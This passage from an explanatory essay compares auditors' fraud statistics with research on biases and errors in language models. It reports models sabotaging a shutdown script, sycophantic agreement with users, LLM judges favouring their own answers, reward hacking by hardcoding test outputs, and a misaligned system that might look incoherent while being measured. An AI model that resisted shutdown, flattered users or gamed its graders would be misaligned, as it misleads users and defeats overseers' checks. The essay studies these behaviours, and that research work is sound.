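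*D* measures how far the first digits of the suspicious amounts depart from Benford's law. It is 9.3 when they all begin with 4, as payments just below the limit do. For the students' amounts it was about 0.04, because 26% of them began with 1 and the other digits were fairly close to the law. The students had seen 20 sample invoices drawn from data that followed the law, which may have guided them. With 8,000 amounts, the statistic would reach 15.5 if about 1.4% were payments just below the limit, but amounts like the students' would have to make up about 22% to have the same effect.

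Linville's clean data make the task look simpler than it is in one respect, because amounts built to fit the law exactly have no random variation. He ran 1,390 comparisons in his ten extra trials. In genuine accounts, about 139 of them should have been significant at the 10% level by chance, but he found four. Genuine accounts would have produced more significant results, many of them false positives.

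Cleary and Thibodeau (2005), in *Applying Digital Analysis Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraud*, warn about this. An auditor who tests each digit separately is far more likely to raise a false alarm than one who runs a single test on all of them. With nine first digits, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

Linville tested 39 digits across four places and treated one significant result as enough to flag the accounts, which would raise the chance of flagging genuine accounts to roughly 86%. Nigrini also advises against testing the first two digits of fewer than 5,000 entries, because random variation can then make several two-digit combinations appear more often than Benford's law predicts.

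Even a test with few false alarms can flag mostly honest accounts if fraud is rare. *The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud* (Durtschi, Hillison and Pacini, 2004) discusses this base-rate problem. Suppose 20 accounts in 1,000 contain fraud, and a test flags 15 of them along with 5% of the 980 honest accounts, or 49. A fraudulent account is then 15 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 15), but only 15 of the 64 flagged accounts, or 23%, contain fraud. If the auditor tested each digit separately and flagged 37% of the honest accounts, only about 5% of the flagged accounts would contain fraud, even if she caught all 20 frauds.

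Durtschi and her co-authors describe a case in which Benford's law helped to find fraud, but they also discuss kinds of fraud that it would miss. An unrecorded bribe leaves no digits to test, and a single false entry of $1 billion adds only one number beginning with 1 to a ledger that may already have thousands. Much of the fraud at WorldCom went through adjustments that managers made outside the general ledger. Nigrini recommends that auditors check every such adjustment instead of testing the digits.

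Applying the law to election results is more contentious. Suppose between 600 and 900 people vote in each district, and a candidate wins between 50% and 60% of the vote everywhere. Her totals lie between 300 and 540, so none begins with 1, and an honest count fails the first-digit test badly. In 2011 the political scientists Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook argued that digit tests could not reliably tell fair elections from fraudulent ones. Walter Mebane, who had worked on tests of second digits, disputed their analysis and argued that digits could still help diagnose fraud. In either case, an analyst needs to know what honest totals look like in districts of that size before calling a pattern suspicious.

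### Numbers that language models choose

Analyzing numbers from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also requires a baseline. These models write text by assigning probabilities to what could come next, and they produce some numbers much more often than others even when every answer is equally good.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models with public weights for a random whole number within a range and calculated the probability of each answer. He compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. All 15 spread their choices less evenly afterwards. One small Google model spread its choices fairly evenly before tuning, but the tuned version chose 17 from the numbers 1 to 30 almost every time when Ansari wrote the start of its reply.

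The table shows how often typical models chose certain kinds of number from 1 to 100. A value of 1.00 means they chose that kind as often as they would if every number were equally likely. The second and third rows leave out 100.

| Kind of number | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoints, 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

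A fraud examiner would recognise this pattern. According to Linville, people who invent amounts often avoid those that end in 0 or 5, presumably because they look made up. But Ansari had asked the models to make up a number, so there was nothing to hide. The models may have picked up the pattern from people. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), another study of numbers chosen by language models, cites an online survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. Ansari's results show that the pattern appeared with tuning, but not where it came from.

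Models also differ in which numbers they pick most often. Tuning made the number 17 more likely in ten of the 15 models and less likely in the other five, which would be surprising if they had all learned the same objective. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* found that the bias persisted in newer model versions and at high "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random.

A preference can have a purely mechanical cause. Ranga (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, trained models from scratch on an artificial language of numbers and found that they favoured numbers that often occur inside others, as 12 does inside 112 and 312. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, switched off one neuron in a small model that was choosing numbers from 1 to 40, and the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. They don't claim to know how training produced the original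 preference, but their experiment shows that researchers can change a model's favourite number without finding any purpose behind it.

### When the model gets the number wrong

Preferences of this kind can affect answers that are supposed to be correct. Shao and co-authors found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six language models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, instead of 10%.

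The lean toward small digits was stronger in Mistral-7B's wrong answers, where the first incorrect digit roughly followed Benford's law. An auditor who took a fit with the law as a sign of honest data would have found these incorrect digits reassuring.

These mistakes would also tend to make numbers too small. If the correct first digits are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and the wrong ones follow Benford's law, about 70% of the errors will be too low. If a model that made such mistakes kept a company's books, it would tend to overstate profit when it misread expenses and understate profit when it misread sales. The direction of the error in profit would depend on the account, with no objective involved.

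To test whether the preference for small digits caused some of the mistakes, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons most closely tied to the digit 1 in four models. The models then wrote fewer 1s and corrected some of their mistakes, up to 5% of all answers on one task. But they also got some problems wrong they had previously solved, so overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The researchers found a strong correlation between the digits in the training text and the preferences of the neurons, but they don't claim that the text caused the bias, which they would need to change the training data to test. The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

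Digit tests could still help a developer who suspects that a model is inventing figures it was supposed to measure. If the model reports hundreds of thermometer readings and almost none end in 0 or 5, it may never have read the thermometer. The developer would need to compare these readings with genuine ones, and finding no difference would not rule out invention. According to the Luxembourg School of Business's *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?*, data made up by language models can look surprisingly realistic, but its statistical pattern depends heavily on the wording of the request. A change in the digits may therefore be due only to a change in the instructions.

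The developer could adapt Thomas's comparison of profits and losses to check whether a model favours a particular outcome. Suppose a model reports its own test scores and needs at least 90 to pass. A surplus of 90s and a shortage of 89s might mean that it raises failing scores to passing ones, or only that it has a bias towards the number 90. She could then give it a test in which lower scores are better and 89 is the highest passing score. If the surplus moves to 89, a bias towards the number 90 can't explain it. But the digits would look the same whether the model had a goal of passing or training had only given it a tendency to report passing scores.

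## Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI systems

Developers can give an AI system the same task many times with no memory of its earlier answers, a test that auditors can seldom run on a clerk. A language model's output is usually partly random, so its answers may differ from run to run. Developers can see whether the system repeats one mistake or makes a new one each time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to study how AI systems fail. The question was whether very capable systems would consistently pursue goals that nobody intended, or would be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. This is the closest AI research has come to the auditor's question about fraud and error.

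### Splitting the error in two

Let *y* be the correct answer to a task, *f* the system's answer on one run, and *m* its average answer over many runs. Then

average of (*f* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)².

The left side is the system's error. The first term on the right is the square of its statistical bias, which is the gap between its average answer and the correct one. The second is its variance, the spread of its answers around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

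error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

The share of an AI system's error that comes from variance is 0 if the system makes exactly the same mistake on every run, and 1 if its mistakes average out to the correct answer. For a set of tasks, the share is the total variance across all the tasks divided by the total error.

The table applies the formula to four invented systems.

| What happens | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
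|---|---|---|---|
| A bug adds 2 on every run | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A system with a misaligned objective adds 2 on every run | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A fault adds 2 or subtracts 2, with equal chances | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A system with a misaligned objective adds 2 on one run in ten, chosen at random | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the average answer is 0.2 too high, so the squared bias is 0.04. The squared error is 4 on a tenth of the runs and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.4. The remaining 0.36 is variance.

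The first two rows are identical, although one system has a goal and the other doesn't. The last row would also look the same if a bug added 2 on one run in ten, perhaps because two parts of a program occasionally finished in the wrong order. Error-incoherence therefore distinguishes repeatable errors from unrepeatable ones, but it can't show whether an error comes from a bug or an objective. The truncation bug that halved the Vancouver index would have an error-incoherence of 0, because replaying the same trades would produce the same wrong figure.

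A system with a goal may have reason to act on it only at random. A thief who steals from every account is easier to catch than one who steals from a few randomly chosen ones, and a good poker player doesn't bluff on every hand. In many games the best strategy is to randomise, so a perfect player's moves would look highly incoherent if someone measured them this way.

The measure also ignores direction, because squaring removes the sign. A system that always subtracts 2 scores the same as one that always adds 2. If a system adds 2 to half its invoices and subtracts 2 from the others, and repeats the same error whenever it processes the same invoice, its error-incoherence is 0, yet nobody gains overall. An auditor checking whether errors favor one side adds them up across different items, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare repeated answers to the same item.

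The two approaches can give very different results for the refund system described earlier. Its errors were typically about $20 in either direction, and it underpaid by 40 cents on average, so customers lose $400,000 a month whether or not the errors are repeatable. If the system gives the same wrong refund whenever it sees the same claim, its error-incoherence is 0. If it makes a different error on each run, the squared bias is 0.16, the variance is about 400, and error-incoherence is 0.9996.

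### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested AI systems on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and on SWE-bench, in which a system repairs faults in real software. They also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with public weights. These were frontier models in the summer of 2025, as the researchers note in their summary, and developers have since released several newer generations.

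They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they made ten versions of each question, each preceded by a different set of example questions, and ran each version three times. For SWE-bench, they ran each repair task 30 times and recorded which tests the repaired software passed.

The researchers needed a correct answer for every task because bias is measured as distance from the right answer, and they assumed that the answer keys contained no mistakes. If a key were wrong, a model that was consistently right would look consistently biased. Post Office investigators had the same problem when they treated Horizon's figure as correct.

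In all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions require more reasoning and also leave a model less sure of its answer. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The answers with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers found a similar difference between long and short attempts at the same SWE-bench task.

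One critic has proposed another explanation, that longer answers vary more because of the questions, whichever model is answering. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning might support only one or two of the options, while a longer chain could support any of them. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

Another of the paper's results suggests that extra reasoning may not itself make errors less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. A model that reasons for much longer than usual without being told to may be stuck.

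Combining answers reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each GPQA option over as many as 32 runs. As expected in theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and the bias stayed the same. In the table's last row, averaging nine runs would cut the variance from 0.36 to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. The system's objective and the total it adds would not change.

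### Larger models and the trouble with a ratio

The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models gave similar results on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models grew larger. They also report an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals and companies, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In their summary, they describe the overall relationship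 between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because error-incoherence is a ratio. If a system adds a fixed amount to the correct answer on a fraction *p* of its runs and is otherwise correct, its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, whatever the amount. If a developer then reduces the mistake from half of runs to a tenth, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the system has become more accurate and more consistent.

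Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that this problem could account for the results on size. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. When a model answers with a single letter, this version counts almost all of its error as variance if its most common answer is correct. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

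| Nine answers to one question | Score from the original code | Score from squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| Three on each option | 0.940 | 0.500 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 | 0.111 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, above a model that chooses evenly among the options. The last column shows the squared-error version, which is less extreme but still gives the most accurate model the highest score.

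For a whole set of questions, a model's error-incoherence is roughly the number of times it departs from its usual answer divided by the number of times it is wrong. Suppose a small model answers the same 100 questions many times. It always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them, is right 80% of the time on another 20, and is always right on the rest. On an average run through the questions, it makes 44 mistakes and departs from its usual answer four times, so its error-incoherence is about 4/44, or 0.09. A larger model is always wrong on five questions, right 80% of the time on ten, and always right on the rest. It makes seven mistakes per run and departs from its usual answer twice, so its error-incoherence is about 2/7, or 0.29, which is about three times the small model's even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

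Graham and colleagues then measured consistency in the original data in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question differed. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each of the three families was less inconsistent than the smallest on all four measures. This reanalysis compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't test the finding about longer reasoning. The effect of the single-letter format also doesn't apply directly to the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on multiple-choice science questions, because the original researchers asked those models for a probability for each option.

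The two papers' findings about model size can both be true, because larger models may change their answers less often even if a larger share of their remaining mistakes is inconsistent. The first result is useful to a developer estimating how often a system will behave unexpectedly, and the second to one investigating a mistake that has already happened.

### What inconsistency says about goals

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a goal that developers did not train for. This conclusion about risk drew more criticism than the measurements did.

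In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM called the paper's definition of incoherence "uninteresting" and accused the researchers of sliding between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. By this definition, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A weak model that keeps failing in the same way is almost as coherent, though it may fail only because the task is too hard. RobertM thought the small models in the experiment with the mathematical surface stopped short of the lowest point for this reason, because they couldn't follow the path. Their failure is therefore little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a different goal.

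He also objected to the ratio. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, but he saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals against his interests.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the broken program counts as coherent. He thought the model with the tiny bias would still be much safer than one with a large bias, because if it pursued an unintended goal on one run, it would be less likely to pursue the same goal on the next. He also defended using small experiments to predict the behavior of much more capable systems, because measured trends in AI have often continued from small models to large ones, and he trusted such trends more than thought experiments. But he accepted that parts of the researchers' blog post had been sloppy, and they revised it to make clear that they were measuring only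 the share of error due to variance.

They also disagreed about deception. Sohl-Dickstein said that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. In a separate exchange with another commenter, RobertM suggested that such a system could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it. Its few test errors might then be honest and scattered, which would make error-incoherence high.

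The same commenter gave a better reason to take consistency seriously. A capable system with a wrong goal would usually identify the action that served that goal and keep choosing it, while nothing would lead a confused system to repeat a particular mistake. If so, a repeated error is more probable under a misaligned objective than under confusion. If, to invent some figures, 90% of errors from a misaligned objective repeat and 30% of errors from confusion do, the likelihood ratio is 3. But many bugs repeat whenever the program receives the same input, and a bias learned in training can also persist from run to run. If 90% of errors from bugs repeat as well, the likelihood ratio between a bug and a misaligned objective is 1, so repetition doesn't help distinguish them. The argument helps a developer decide whether an error has a stable cause, but she still has to find that cause.

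Sohl-Dickstein made an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. Hägele and colleagues account for such goals by dividing bias into two parts. Suppose a retailer wants correct refunds, but its training rewards refunds that are $1 too low, and the system pays $1.50 too little on average. Of that bias, $1 is the gap between what the retailer wanted and what it rewarded, and the other 50 cents is the gap between what it rewarded and what the system does. To separate the two, a developer needs to know what the training rewarded as well as what the system paid. Hägele and colleagues believed that the first gap was negligible in their own tasks, so their experiments provide little evidence about how large it might be elsewhere.

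### Inconsistent answers from misaligned models

Graham and colleagues point out that a system with settled views may also answer differently from run to run because a question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference. In one experiment they cite, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems. Later researchers found that most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the work.

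To reduce these effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were hard to misread and either had high stakes or had a clearly better answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another AI model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models they tested, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, rarely gave incompatible answers to the same question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

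Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did much worse. One was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on examples of insecure code. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, the retrained version claimed on one run to want power and on another to want to make the world better, even if that meant breaking rules.

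A developer who assumed that misaligned systems fail consistently might have cleared this model because its answers varied so much. However, it is a doubtful example of a misaligned objective, because it may have no stable goal. Its score on school mathematics had also fallen from 94% to 78%, so some of the contradictions may come from lost ability. Several other altered models lost no mathematical ability but still contradicted themselves more than standard models did. Graham and colleagues conclude that such models may reveal little about how a coherent misaligned system would behave.

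The researchers' questions may also favour the standard models. Companies train chatbots to answer questions about drink-driving or lost wallets consistently, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions they consider clear-cut resemble the ones this training covers.

Some inconsistency disappears once a developer finds what it depends on. Suppose a system adds 2 to a figure only when its instructions don't mention an audit, and half of the test instructions mention one. Error-incoherence is 0.5 across all the runs, but when the developer separates the two groups, she finds no errors in one and the same error every time in the other. Bugs can also depend on a condition. A faulty date routine, for example, might fail only in the early morning. Few bugs would depend on the mention of an audit, however, so she learns more from the condition than from the score, although training could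 produce such a pattern without giving the system a goal.

Graham and colleagues tried something similar, asking each of 20 factual questions in three ways. One wording might include the promise of a tip, for example, and another a threat. When answers varied noticeably, much more of the variation came from differences among answers to the same wording than from changes in wording.

### Errors that many models share

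A developer can also compare different models on the same task. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for American pupils in their fourth and fifth years of school. The models rated aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils learned over the year.

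The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with the human observers. Models whose ratings came closer to the observers' were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many were worse.

Hardy and Kim then divided the variation in the models' squared errors among the model, the wording of the prompt, the aspect of teaching, the lesson, and combinations of these. They estimated that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. The model alone accounted for about 7% and the prompt alone for about 2%, though the estimate for the prompt was very uncertain, with a range from zero to 58%. Changing the model or rewriting the prompt would therefore be unlikely to fix the ratings.

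This division is weaker evidence that the models share the same bias, because one of its largest parts, about 19%, came from differences in how individual models erred on particular aspects of particular lessons. The direction of the errors is more informative. When Hardy and Kim accounted for whether each rating was too high or too low, a larger share of the variation depended on the lesson and the aspect of teaching, regardless of the model. The models often erred in the same direction on the same item, even when the sizes of their errors differed.

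Errors that models share limit what a developer can gain by combining them. Suppose each model's rating is 2 points too high because of a shared bias, and each also has an independent error with a variance of 4. One model has an average squared error of 2² + 4 = 8. Averaging 16 models reduces it to 2² + 4/16 = 4.25, and adding more models can never bring it below 4. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge, and also tried using only the ratings on which three models agreed. Both methods often weakened the connection between the ratings and what pupils learned.

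When 16 models err in the same direction, a developer doesn't have 16 independent signs of bias, just as an auditor doesn't have three when three estimates rely on one sales forecast. An error shared by models from competing companies is more likely to come from something the models have in common than from a goal peculiar to one of them. Hardy and Kim suspect the cause is the internet text used to train the models, which contains very little real classroom conversation, but they didn't test this by changing the training text. The models were also given only a written extract from each lesson, while the human observers watched it on video, so some of the shared error may come from what the transcripts left out.

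## Training, hidden objectives and errors that favour one side

Models from competing companies can share errors because their developers use similar training methods as well as similar text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose answers for reasons other than accuracy, the chatbot's errors can come to favour whatever those people like.

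### Why chatbots agree with their users

The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had blamed the writer for a personal dispute. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

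The 51% figure alone can't show a bias towards the writer. The forum had blamed every writer in the set, so any disagreement with its verdict had to favour the writer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this problem by telling the same dispute from each side, so a model that clears both writers is favouring whoever asks.

People seem to like sycophantic answers. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated such answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship at issue. This makes it hard to say who benefits, because the user gets approval but perhaps worse advice, while the developer may get a returning customer.

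Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference among raters becomes a lean in the model. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 62% of the time. In the usual statistical model, the gap in reward between the two answers is

*d* = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49.

If every agreeing answer earns the same reward and every correction earns *d* less, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(β*d*), where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. A model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training had odds of 0.25. With β = 4, the odds rise to about 1.8, so the model now agrees about 64% of the time. Training has turned a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree, and the calculation does not assume that the model has a goal of pleasing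 anyone.

The direction of this lean depends on the user. If one user believes that a tax will raise prices and another believes that it won't, the model may agree with both. An analyst who sorted the errors by political side could find them balanced and miss the lean, much as an auditor can miss bias in estimates that raise profit one year and lower it the next. To detect it, she would have to compare each error with what the user had said in that conversation.

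Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others.

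OpenAI believes something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

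### Where the flattery starts

Most sycophancy may start before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small models on three benchmarks, using copies the developers had released from each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, copies trained only on text and sample answers already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as those that had also had preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

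Raters could still have had an indirect influence. Other models trained on human preferences wrote many of the sample answers. The researchers had no access to that earlier training, so they couldn't measure its effect.

One increase in agreement with users is hard to attribute to anyone's preference for agreeable answers. After preference training, the OLMo 3 model sided with users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy 82% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. After a final stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify, it did so 93.5% of the time. If that stage caused the increase, rewarding correct answers made the model more likely to agree with users even on questions that have no correct answer.

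Researchers may disagree about the origins of sycophancy partly because they use the word for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text moved towards an answer that the prompt suggested. Much of this effect was a response to the mere appearance of the answer's letter, which can't be an attempt to please anyone. A sentence noting that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

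The tendency to give in during a conversation appeared later in training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only on text mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave them up more often, at every level of confidence. Preference training reduced this behaviour in one model family and increased it in another.

Yao and colleagues also found that counting changed answers can mislead. A suggestion in the prompt changes an answer only if it moves the model by more than the lead its first choice had. For example, a suggestion worth 2 points will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Later training increased these leads, so models changed fewer answers even where the suggestion moved them just as far. A developer who saw only the errors might think the influence had weakened.

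### Selecting the highest score

Developers also use automatic graders, and these can inflate results even when their mistakes are balanced. Suppose a system writes two answers, each worth 7 out of 10, and the grader's score is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the developer always keeps the higher-scoring answer, its score will be 8 unless the grader marks both answers down, which happens a quarter of the time. That score is therefore 0.5 points too high on average. With four answers, the average overstatement rises to 0.875 points.

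Training can make this worse if the system's answers affect the grader's mistakes. For example, if a grader tests programs on ten inputs, a program that lists the ten expected outputs would pass without solving the problem, and training would reward it as much as a real solution. Shapira and colleagues regard a biased reward from this kind of test as a specification failure, because a correctly specified test would distinguish the two programs.

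### Models that judge their own answers

Many graders are language models, which can favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. A grader that usually picks its own answers may write better ones, so researchers have to separate this bias from differences in quality.

One way is to compare the judge's scores with a more trustworthy opinion. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment of quality from the judge's score for its own answers. If the judge gives itself 8 points and the gold judgment is 7, the excess is 1 point. A developer using this method should also check how the judge scores other models, since it might score every model a point too high.

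A judge can also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the rates are 60% and 55%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge would have made most of those mistakes even if it hadn't written the answer.

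*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) avoids the expense of human quality judgments by comparing answers that other models scored as roughly equal in quality. The scoring cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. But if the scoring models share a bias with the judge, answers with similar scores may differ in quality.

A judge's errors may favour a whole family of models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never score their own answers but may favour models from the same family. It also measures how probable each answer's wording is under the judge model, because earlier research had linked self-preference to familiar wording. A judge that gives higher marks to familiar wording would help its developer's other models without recognising them or aiming to help them.

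### Repairs that leave a lean behind

Developers can also make a system's errors favour one side by fixing some faults sooner than others. Suppose a system has 100 faults that raise its test scores and 100 that lower them. The developers investigate low scores but not high ones, so they repair 80 of the faults that lower scores and only 30 of those that raise them. Of the 90 faults that remain, 70 (78%) raise scores. Managers create the same pattern when they search the books only for corrections that raise profit.

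Complaints can bias a system in the opposite direction, since customers seldom report mistakes in their own favour. If a retailer's developers fix only the refund errors that customers report, a system that was accurate on average will start to overpay.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update provides weak evidence of one-sided scrutiny. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to launch because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

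A fault that pleased users therefore got through the review. A fault that annoyed them would probably have delayed the launch, but one case can't show that. OpenAI also acted quickly once the problem was public. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began to withdraw the update on Monday. A better test of one-sided repair would use a developer's own fault records to compare how long faults that please users last with how long faults that annoy them last.

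### Insecure code and political subjects

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a bias that is harder to explain. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

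The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's background instructions. In some versions, the code was for a bank or a government organisation, or for a group based in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs. None of these details affected the task. They ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. They used DeepSeek's publicly released model directly, so filters in the company's app could not have influenced the results.

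R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the instructions included no such details, and in 27.2% when they stated that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, a gap of at least 8.2 percentage points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, three or four would show a gap that large even if the details had no effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, but it doesn't describe a correction for the number of comparisons. Still, chance would not usually concentrate the increases on subjects an analyst could have named beforehand.

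The Tibet example also changes two things, because the baseline instructions mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A comparison with an industrial control system in the United States would isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet.

The grading is another possible weakness. CrowdStrike used a language model to score the code, and a human annotator checked 85 of the answers. The grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. But code written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, and if the grader marked such code more harshly, it would create a gap even where the code was equally secure. The 85 checked answers are too few to rule this out, because there were 121 versions of the instructions.

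CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with negative qualities, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On this explanation, the insecure code comes from a bias learned in training, even though it would help anyone who wanted to attack those groups.

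R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after preparing a detailed plan for the task. These refusals fit the idea that training taught the model to avoid the subject. They are weaker evidence about the insecure code, which may have a different cause.

CrowdStrike sells security products and promotes one of them on the same page as the result. This commercial interest is a reason to look carefully at how it presents the figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies a purpose that CrowdStrike considered unlikely.

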